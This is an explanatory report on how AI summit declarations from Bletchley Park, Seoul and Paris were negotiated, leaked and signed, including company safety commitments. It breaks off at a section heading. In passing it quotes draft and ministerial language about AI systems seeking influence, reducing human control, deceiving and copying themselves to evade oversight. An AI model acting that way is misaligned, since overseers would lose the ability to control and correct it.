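# How AI Summit Declarations Are Negotiated, Leaked and Signed

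## How a summit declaration is drafted, leaked and signed

An AI summit declaration is a short political text that governments adopt or sign at an international meeting on artificial intelligence. The first came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Separate summits have dealt with military AI, and in 2026 governments also issued texts outside the main series. These texts are not legally binding, but governments still bargain over the wording because the list of signatories is public and diplomats reuse agreed language in later texts.

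The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, and the G20, which adds the large emerging economies, were producing summit texts with very little formal structure long before the AI summits began. Boehm notes in *Whither the Gs* that neither group has a permanent secretariat, a charter or a vote. The country holding the presidency runs the preparations, and members usually decide by consensus. The AI summits follow much the same pattern, with a new host each time.

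### From first draft to published list

The host begins by choosing a theme and a guest list. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), hosts have typically decided who takes part, and the focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. These choices give the host influence before drafting begins. A government that isn't invited can't take part in the drafting, and one that dislikes the theme has to argue for adding its concerns to someone else's outline. The paper also raises the option of having a small group of the most advanced AI nations decide on new participants instead of the host.

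The host government usually acts as penholder, meaning it writes the draft and decides which changes go in. The UN Security Council uses this term for the member or members that start and chair the informal drafting of a text. The Council's working methods encourage penholders to share drafts early and to discuss most of them with every member in at least one round of consultations. Those methods do not apply to a summit host, which can show the draft to its allies first and leave out proposed edits.

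The draft goes next to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate for their leaders before a summit. (Bloomberg's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018) also mentions assistants known as sous-sherpas and yaks.) Each sherpa checks the draft against their leader's priorities and sends back edits.

The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide aimed partly at students, gives the clearest written account of what happens to those edits. The chair takes delegates through the text passage by passage. If nobody proposes a change, the passage is provisionally agreed. If delegates cannot settle a proposed change within a reasonable time, the disputed words go into square brackets, with a slash between rival wordings, and the meeting moves on. On the second reading, delegates work only on the bracketed text. They often drop objections between readings because they have seen the whole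 text, heard from their capitals, or struck a private bargain with the other side. A text with no brackets left is a "clean text", and a strong convention discourages anyone from reopening it.

Between rounds the penholder may circulate a compilation text, which shows each proposed change with the name of the delegation behind it. The UN's sample compilation text is a mock resolution on chocolate in which the European Union and the G-77, a bloc of developing countries, want to delete the word "Swiss". A leaked compilation text is far more useful to an outsider than a leaked clean text because it shows who objected.

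Drafters save time by reusing agreed language, which is wording that states have already accepted in an earlier text. A delegate who objects to such a phrase has to explain why the same government accepted it last time. Agreed language can also have a settled meaning that a newcomer would not guess. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), published by the UN's training institute, UNITAR, reprints a legal opinion on the phrase "takes note of", whose meaning delegates on the UN's budget committee had questioned. In 2001 the General Assembly reiterated that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Changing "welcomes" to "takes note of" between two drafts therefore removes an endorsement, though a casual reader would hardly notice.

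The penholder can finalize the text through a silence procedure, which means circulating it with a deadline and treating it as agreed unless someone objects in time. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. Security Council members try to allow at least 24 hours so that delegations can consult their capitals, and any member may ask for longer. The procedure puts pressure on a lone dissenter, who has to speak up and risk being blamed for obstruction. UNITAR's timeline of a typical negotiation lists the threat that someone will break silence as a separate stage, just before adoption.

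Negotiators usually finish the text shortly before leaders arrive. Fabricius (2025) reports in *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders’ Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* that sherpas for the November 2025 G20 summit reached agreement at 8.30 on the Friday morning, after more than five days of talks and a final session through the night. The leaders met the next day. If a text is open for others to join, the host then publishes a list of signatories, meaning the states, organisations or companies listed, whether the host says they "signed" or "endorsed" the text.

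### Consensus and open signature

Under consensus, a text passes when no participant objects, so one objector can block it. The penholder then has to soften the passage, trade it for something else or give up. According to the UN guide, such compromises can leave the final language unclear. This is one reason summit texts can be vague. When talks fail, the General Assembly can still call a vote, but the G7 and G20 have no voting procedure.

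Under open signature, no invited country can veto the text. The host consults as much as it likes, settles the wording and invites others to sign. Countries that object can decline to sign, which leaves the wording unchanged but makes the disagreement visible in the list of signatories. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60 countries signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

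Governments that attend a summit do not always sign its declaration, so the number of delegations is a poor guide to the number of signatories. The Seoul summit of May 2024 had the same 28 participants as Bletchley, but China, which had signed the Bletchley text, did not sign the Seoul Declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China later signed in Paris.

In practice, consensus means agreement among the countries that take part. The United States boycotted the preparations for the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and AFP's *Draft joint statement ready for G20 leaders' summit* (2025) reported that officials of the participating countries had finished a text without it. By staying away, the United States gave up the chance to block or edit the text. A leader can also withdraw support just after agreeing to a declaration, as President Donald Trump did at the G7 summit in Canada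 in June 2018. According to Bloomberg, he was upset at how the host had treated him.

A summit can also use both methods at once. Before the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, the United States promoted "gift baskets", statements that smaller groups of willing states issued alongside the common text. More than 30 countries joined fourteen of them. The common text could stay modest while the keener states went further. Similarly, at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies made voluntary safety commitments in a document separate from the states' declaration. These commitments covered their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time.

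### What a host can publish

A host that expects trouble from a major power can change the form of the text as well as the words.

A declaration in the name of all participants has the most weight, but it also gives each of them the most leverage. The title of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) implies that every country attending agreed, so a government could not comfortably attend and then decline to endorse it. If a major power objects to such a text, the host has to weaken it or give up the claim to represent all participants. The host can keep the wording by opening the declaration for signature instead, but this makes the disagreement public.

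A call is easier to launch than a declaration. One or more governments write an appeal and ask other governments, and sometimes companies, to join. Nobody can veto it. A major power that disagrees can ignore it, and its absence embarrasses the host less because a call isn't presented as representing everyone. But a call also carries less authority, because even a long list of signatories can leave out the states and firms that build the most advanced systems.

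A host can issue a chair's statement without anyone's agreement, because the text appears in the host's or chair's own name. The G8 (the G7 with Russia) worked this way for five years running. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed*, lists Kananaskis in 2002, Evian, Sea Island, Gleneagles and St Petersburg in 2006 as summits where the host leader summarised the discussion. At other summits officials negotiated the text, often until hours before publication. Koch added in May 2017 that, to her group's knowledge, leaders had never prepared a declaration, failed to agree on it at the summit and issued a chair's summary instead. Trump's withdrawal came thirteen months later. A chair's statement protects a host from that kind of humiliation, but other governments can disown any line of it, and the next penholder cannot easily cite it as agreed language.

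Publishing nothing avoids a dispute over wording and does little harm to a host that never promised a text. But a host that announced one and then dropped it has to explain why, or observers will supply their own explanation.

### Why people leak drafts

In June 1995, before Canada hosted the G7 in Halifax, the Canadian opposition politician Nelson Riis gave the press a draft communiqué dated 27 May. Unusually, he did so under his own name. As an opposition politician, he had an interest in embarrassing the host government, but the release alone does not show that this was his motive.

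Scholars of anonymous leaks have had to rely on interviews, surveys and press archives. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of leaking in the United States government, starts from Stephen Hess's 1984 list of motives: officials leak to feel important, win favour with a reporter, help or hurt a policy, settle a grudge, float a trial balloon or expose an abuse. Pozen adds counter-leaks, which respond to earlier disclosures, and leaks through carelessness. In a Harvard survey of senior officials from the mid-1980s, 42 percent of respondents had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press, and the reason they gave most often was to counter false or misleading information. Only half of the officials responded, and the survey's designers thought the true share was higher.

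Several of these motives could lead someone to leak a summit draft. A ministry or campaign group that dislikes a passage can rally critics while there is still time to change it. A host can leak a draft to see how companies or allies react, and disown it if the reaction is bad. A negotiator can make a position harder to abandon by leaking it to the press, since giving way would then look like defeat. A rival can embarrass the host by showing how little the draft contains.

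The best data on leaks come from trade talks. Castle and Pelc collected 120 leaks from 2006 to 2015 for *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations* (2019). The leaks clustered around novel legal provisions and mostly served parties that wanted to limit commitments. Most appeared to come from the European Union. Castle and Pelc also looked closely at one leak from the talks between Canada and the EU, and found that a negotiating text drew more negative coverage when leaked than when officials released the same text. On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace published leaked documents from trade talks between the EU and the United States. The next day the French president, François Hollande, announced that he rejected the deal, though the timing does not prove that the leak changed his mind.

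These findings apply only partly to AI declarations. Unlike trade agreements, declarations are not binding, so a leaker at an AI summit has less to win back. The pattern around novel provisions probably applies better, because most of the vocabulary for governing AI is too new to be protected by long use.

Some apparent leaks are plants, which a government arranges or tolerates while appearing not to. Pozen argues that the White House relies on them to reach foreign governments, test opinion and explain secret policies without officially acknowledging them. Plants work only if readers cannot tell them from real leaks, so, as Pozen puts it, "Plants need to be watered with leaks." Most disclosures fall between the two, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". To judge where one falls, he would ask how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure matches what the president wants, and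 how likely the president would be to approve of that official releasing it in that way. Even leading journalists told him they often do not know how much permission their sources had.

Sagar (2013), replying to Pozen, doubts that strategy explains so much of the executive's failure to stop leaks. He argues that legal, technological and political constraints, which are easy to underestimate, prevent the executive from stopping them. Their dispute concerns classified information inside one government. Many governments hold a summit draft at once, which makes it even harder to say whether a leak was authorized. A foreign ministry may approve a disclosure that the host has forbidden, so the same newspaper story can be a deliberate plant by one government and a breach of confidence to the other.

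The possibility of a leak may change what negotiators do. Fehrler and Hahn modelled committees that meet in secret but fear disclosure, and tested the model in experiments. They predict that such a committee will approve projects about as often as a formally open one, and will recommend rejection whenever its members have shared precise information with each other. Sherpas do not vote on projects, so the parallel is loose, but the prediction is a reason to doubt that confidential drafting is as candid as it looks.

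### Bargaining at two tables, and deciding whom to send

A leader at a summit bargains with foreign governments and with people at home at the same time. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. Level I is the bargain between negotiators. Level II is the decision at home to accept it, which involves party figures, agencies, interest groups and advisers. Putnam calls this decision ratification and uses the word broadly. A parliament can ratify by a vote, but a ministry, an industry or public opinion can also ratify by going along. A non-binding AI declaration normally needs no vote, so it depends on this informal kind of ratification.

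Putnam's central term is the win-set, the set of all possible Level I agreements that would gain enough support at home in a simple yes-or-no decision. Two governments with win-sets *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> can agree only on a text that lies in both, so the intersection *W*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *W*<sub>B</sub> must not be empty. Consensus among many states requires a text that lies in every win-set. Adding a participant can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it.

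Suppose the language on regulation can run from 0 (none) to 10 (strict). Government A wants 0 but could defend anything up to 6 at home. Government B wants 10 but could defend anything down to 4. They can agree on any text between 4 and 6. If A's legislature now refuses anything above 5, the range narrows to between 4 and 5, which is closer to what A wants. If it refuses anything above 3, no text can pass. A smaller win-set, meaning the range of texts a government can defend at home, is therefore a bargaining advantage as long as it still overlaps with the other side's. This gives every negotiator a reason to exaggerate domestic opposition.

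Putnam's main case, the 1978 Bonn economic summit, shows how misleading public positions can be. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to the end to be reluctant about a spending programme that he privately favoured and could hardly have enacted without foreign pressure. American negotiators sometimes invited their counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. Putnam also mentions the American arms-for-hostages talks with Iran, which collapsed as soon as they became public. A leak can force negotiators to face the question of domestic approval before they are ready.

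*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges the theory with archival research. Putnam himself presented the two tables as a metaphor that might one day become a theory. The metaphor is most useful as a reminder to ask who at home gains from a leader's choice.

Governments also choose whom to send. A leader who attends gets a public platform but is tied to whatever the text says. A deputy can give a hostile speech and spare the leader the group photograph. Sending a minister keeps the matter technical and lets the delegation say that the capital must decide. Sending nobody may please opponents of the summit at home, but it gives up influence over informal talks. Hosts also care about rank. Fabricius reported that South Africa refused an American proposal for President Cyril Ramaphosa to hand over the G20 presidency to the acting US ambassador.

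A leader can skip a summit while their sherpa goes on negotiating the declaration. When two leaders skipped the G20 summit in New Delhi in September 2023, Mukherjee, in *G20 Summit Joint Communique decoded*, asked what this would mean for a text that still needed every member's consent. The United States went much further in 2025, staying out of both the preparations and the summit.

### Reading a change between draft and final text

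A phrase that stands in a draft and is missing from the final text shows that the wording changed. It does not show who objected, or why. The penholder may have cut the phrase to save space, traded it for another, moved it to a side document or dropped it in anticipation of an objection that nobody had yet made. Different records support different claims:

- Two versions with known dates show what changed between those dates. Without the versions in between, they do not show how many times the wording moved.
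- A compilation text shows which delegation asked for which change in that round. Delegations may have shifted since, and most withhold final approval until they have seen the whole.
- An official speaking on the record establishes the reason that a government wants to give. Schmidt's conduct at Bonn is a warning against treating this as the real one.
- An unnamed official in a newspaper establishes less, because the reader cannot tell a planted story from a leak.
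- A missing signature shows that a government did not accept the text as a whole. It does not pick out the offending line.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes both refusals to the statement's mention of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It presents this inference as fact and cites a single press report for it. Two governments can refuse the same text for different reasons, so each refusal needs its own evidence.

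According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the list of signatories grew from 28 participants at Bletchley to more than 60 countries in Paris. The Paris Call of November 2026 allowed companies to sign too.

| Date | Meeting or text | Host country | Form of text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Declaration | 28 participants, including the United States and China |
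| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom | Declaration, with separate company commitments | China attended and did not sign the declaration |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France | Statement open for signature | More than 60 countries, without the United States and the United Kingdom |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | India | Declaration | The United States and China both signed |
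| November 2026 | Paris Call | France | Call | Governments and companies |

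## Bletchley Park 2023 and Seoul 2024: texts agreed before the leaders met

In June 2023 the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose a narrow theme, the safety of frontier models. According to Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023), Britain's main objective was a joint international approach to AI. About 100 people from 28 nations were due to meet at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would meet companies and experts on the first day, and Sunak would meet a smaller group of governments and companies on the second.

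Nineteen of the 28 participating countries already belonged to at least one of three bodies that work on AI: the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the Global Partnership on AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists the nine that belonged to none of them: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Russia did not take part.

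### The October draft and the final text

On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* on a draft communiqué, dated 16 October, that Bloomberg had seen. A separate document gave 25 October, a week before the summit opened, as the target for final wording. A person familiar with the matter told them that Britain was already close to a final version.

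Britain published the declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had endorsed, at the start of the first day. Sunak's smaller meeting took place the day after, so nobody there could have changed the text.

Bloomberg printed only excerpts from the draft, but they are long enough to compare with the published declaration.

| Subject | Draft and accompanying documents, October 2023 | Declaration, 1 November 2023 |
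|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI systems | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
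| How control could fail | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Systems whose developers carry special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Evaluation metrics | "clear" | "appropriate" |
| How AI is to be designed and used | "must be" | "should be" |

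The word "catastrophic", which made the headline in October, stayed in. The change from "significant" to "serious" in the same sentence makes little difference and may only have avoided a repetition, since "significant" replaced "dangerous" later in the sentence. The removal of "dangerous" looks more deliberate, because the word occurs four times in the passages that Bloomberg quoted and nowhere in the final text.

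The most important cut was the clause about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which described a specific way people could lose control of AI. The final text refers instead to "alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. A reader new to the subject would not learn from it that anyone feared a system might work against human control. Negotiators also downgraded misuse and loss of control from the most significant risks to "substantial" ones that "may" arise.

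Every change made the language milder. Bloomberg's excerpts do not show whether a government asked for this or Britain softened the text in advance to keep the support of 28 countries.

Some passages in the final text look like accommodations to particular governments. According to documents that Milligan and Deutsch saw, the European Commission wanted any common approach to match the EU's own AI legislation. The final declaration allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by level of risk. The preceding sentence recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which would suit a government that wanted lighter rules. The Commission and a government that disliked its law could therefore each cite a line in support. This reading is plausible from the wording, but no official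 has confirmed it in the published accounts.

Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who thought the summit's scope had widened late in the process to include nearer-term risks. The published declaration has a paragraph that describes fairness, bias, privacy and similar concerns as all "critically important", but this paragraph may already have been in the October draft, in a part that Bloomberg did not quote.

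The declaration left out two British plans: follow-up meetings every six months and a yearly "state of the science" report compiled by an expert panel. In the declaration, the countries only look forward to meeting again in 2024 and resolve to support a network of scientific research. Britain announced the report separately, in a statement by the chair, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in charge.

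Bloomberg's source could have been almost anyone who had the documents. The British government may have planted the story, since it portrayed Sunak as leading the world on a serious subject and the unnamed source praised Britain's progress. But the story also disclosed what the European Commission wanted, and Britain had sent the draft to every participant.

### The invitation to China

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that Britain had invited China. According to HuffPost UK, he argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". His confirmation came at an awkward time, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Some Conservative members of parliament wanted the government to label China a threat.

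The week before the summit, Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss published a letter asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She was "deeply disturbed" by it, according to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, and wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak kept the invitation open. LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reported that on 26 October he said he could not be completely certain that Chinese officials would come, even though Beijing had accepted.

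China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. On the first day, China joined the declaration, which commits it in general terms to cooperate with the other countries on frontier AI risk. Sunak later told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had predicted no agreement with it was possible, and that "both were wrong."

On the second day, Sunak chaired a session for governments that Britain called "like-minded", and afterwards announced that governments and AI companies would work together on testing new models before release. Reuters reported that day that China was not on the list of countries behind the testing agreement and that its representatives had not taken part in the talks. VOA, the American state broadcaster, also reported that China did not participate.

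On 3 November the Chinese ministry contradicted them, telling Reuters that Wu had attended the second-day ministerial meeting (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*). Britain had not listed him as a participant, and he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. A British spokesperson refused to discuss individual countries, so the only source for Wu's attendance is his own ministry. Nobody disputes that China stayed out of the testing agreement.

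Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, gave the only on-the-record British explanation, saying on the Wednesday that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. Reuters mentioned two other possible reasons, that Britain wanted to present a united front and that Wu was junior to the other people in the room. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not backed the testing agreement.

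### Which leaders came to Bletchley

Eleven days before the summit, Bloomberg reported that President Joe Biden, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz and the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau would not attend. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader apart from Sunak who had agreed to go. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had not decided, and he ultimately did not attend either.

The absent leaders sent officials of different ranks. Biden sent Vice President Kamala Harris and was expected to send his commerce secretary too. Germany planned to send its digital minister and Canada its industry minister. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen attended herself.

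For most absences, the press accounts give no reason from the leader concerned. Bloomberg's unnamed sources cited the war in Gaza to explain why Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, did not come as planned and why von der Leyen's trip was in doubt for a while. LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* (2023) also said the conflict had taken up world leaders' attention, but this was the reporter's explanation. Asked whether other leaders were snubbing Sunak, his spokesman answered "No, not at all", according to LBC's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders* (2023). The spokesman declined to comment on reports that Britain had upgraded China's invitation to President Xi Jinping himself.

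The absences had no visible effect on the declaration because officials had already negotiated it. The United States, Germany, Canada, France and Israel all endorsed it without their leaders present. But the absences did matter for Sunak's standing. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the summit was partly about Sunak "appearing as a world leader", so "it does matter who turns up".

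The United States also competed for attention. Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit opened, and on the first day Harris gave a speech in London announcing an American AI safety institute. Cleverly denied that this had overshadowed Britain. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government in London, Gill wrote that the American moves could have made Britain look lightweight, and noted that key delegates confirmed very late. Gill still judged the results to be near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

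The testing agreement, one of those results, had little substance. Perrigo noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised in June to give Britain early or priority access to their models, and that Sunak did not explain what the November agreement added. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access.

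### Seoul: different texts for different circles

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the hosts followed the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministerial meeting. This time they gave the leaders and the ministers separate documents.

The leaders met first, in a virtual session hosted by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak, and adopted the Seoul Declaration there, according to The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*. Officials had almost certainly settled the wording in advance, because a single video call leaves no time to negotiate nine paragraphs and an annex.

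Ten countries and the EU signed this declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. VOA had named the same group in its account of the second-day talks at Bletchley in November 2023.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all the government texts. In theirs, the leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or the ministers' text at Seoul, though both mention human rights. An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, set out a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety, mostly through the new government safety institutes.

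Ministers from a wider group issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day, and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it. China could have signed but did not, although its representatives attended in person and joined that day's discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China was not part of the leaders' session that adopted the Seoul Declaration, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes it as refraining from signing that text.

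Like China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign at Seoul, although the EU, of which Ireland is a member, did. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories, and New Zealand also joined the Bletchley Declaration that October. The government texts give no reasons for the missing names.

The ministers' statement was much more specific than the Bletchley text. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from models able to help non-state actors build chemical or biological weapons. They also named models able to "evade human oversight", including by deception or by copying themselves without permission. Negotiators had cut a similar idea from the Bletchley draft six months earlier. China did not sign the ministers' statement, but this is only weak evidence that it had objected to the idea at Bletchley. Two other Bletchley countries did not sign either,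 and the statement contained plenty of other new language that any of the three might have disliked.

The British press release made the ministers' text sound firmer than it was. It described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", meaning agreed points at which a model's capabilities become too risky without safeguards. The ministers said they planned to identify thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. Much of the text also covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, which excludes any that a government or army keeps private.

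### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day at Seoul. They came from the United States, Europe, South Korea, Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates, and included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Others joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition on 7 February 2025, by which time the total was twenty.

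*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes several of the eight commitments, and the British government's announcement and a later UN agency report describe others. The companies undertook to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
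- set out what they would do if a model reached those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds;
- test their models by attacking them as an adversary would ("red-teaming") and protect the model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model;
- put accountable governance in place and be open with the public about their approach;
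- publish a safety framework covering severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The fourth promise is stronger than anything governments accepted at either summit. The UK government put it near the top of its announcement. But each company would set its own thresholds and so decide when the promise applied.

In their own declaration, the leaders "note" the company commitments but, two sentences later, use the warmer "welcome" for the Statement of Intent. In UN usage, "takes note of" is neutral. Summit drafters need not follow that convention, but diplomats know it.

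### How many companies kept the promise

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest commitment to check, since the document is either on a company's website or not. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, ran a Seoul Commitment Tracker for the original sixteen companies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the tracker's results after the February 2025 deadline: six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that missed at least one component.

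METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a higher count because its only criterion is whether a framework exists. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other two were Nvidia and the coding company Magic. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

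The deadline does seem to have prompted some companies to act. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found in the same month that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies. The count had not risen by September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also found twelve developers with frameworks.

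Publishing a framework is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have reached 54 percent.

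The companies never promised at Seoul to meet aviation standards, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But two findings bear directly on the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider", although at Seoul they had promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds.

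The frameworks have also changed since publication. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from the companies that had revised theirs. Of the changes traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. In their changelogs and announcements, the companies failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes by a strict standard and 30 percent by a lenient one. A Claude language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually. No second human coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall direction.

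The EU and California have since given the frameworks legal weight. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send updates to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The Seoul commitments helped establish this kind of document but did not make it a legal requirement.

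### How harmonious the first two summits were

The first two summits have a reputation for harmony, mainly because so many governments signed the texts and nobody walked out. *From Turing to Tomorrow* treats it as undisputed that Bletchley began a process of consensus-building. Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote soon after the summit that the relationships and trust formed there were arguably as important as the commitments. ITPro was critical, titling its article *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

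Perrigo found that attendees disagreed on something as basic as whether to restrict access to powerful models or have developers release them openly. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told him that the summit had not had enough room to find greater consensus on this. Vidushi Marda of the nonprofit REAL ML complained that civil society delegates were mostly American and British and could not see how the important decisions were made. Kak thought the AI industry had captured the whole conversation.

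Governments had their own differences. Before the summit, one senior British minister privately told Bloomberg that American technology companies might press Biden to keep regulation light. Another expected China to push for stronger state control. Neither dispute had to be settled at Bletchley because, as Perrigo observed, officials did not try to agree on enforceable rules.

The small guest list only partly explains the agreement at Bletchley. Leaving out most of the world spared Britain many possible objections, and nineteen of the 28 countries already worked together elsewhere. But the list also included the United States, China, India and the EU, which could have quarrelled seriously. The hosts at Seoul used much the same list, and China did not sign.

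General wording probably did more to secure signatures. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in a promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. A government can sign that promise without changing anything it does. The Seoul ministers wrote about particular weapons and ways a model could escape control, and three of the countries that had accepted the vaguer text did not sign the new one. This is suggestive evidence at best, because there are only two summits to compare and none of the three countries gave a reason. A scheduling conflict or a dispute about something else could explain a missing signature.

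Issues that general wording could not cover went into separate texts. Including the testing agreement in the Bletchley Declaration would have risked losing either the agreement or China's endorsement, and Britain kept both by holding the agreement until the second day. Britain also released *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in its own name, separately from the agreed text. At Seoul, the companies promised to stop in extreme cases, and no government had to say whether it would enforce that promise.

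The governments at Bletchley Park reached a real but limited agreement in 2023. They accepted in writing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, which was new for a group that included both the United States and China. The declaration did not commit them to signing later ones, and fifteen months later Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, refused to sign the Paris declaration.

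## Paris, February 2025: the leaked draft and the final statement

In the week before the AI Action Summit in Paris, the AI news site Transformer published *Leaked*, which reproduces a full draft of the summit statement dated 30 January 2025. Fifteen months earlier, Bloomberg had printed only excerpts from the Bletchley draft. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February, and the final text came out as the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It is almost the same as the leaked draft. The drafters had made the most important changes before 30 January, in versions that few outsiders saw.

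### Why France widened the agenda

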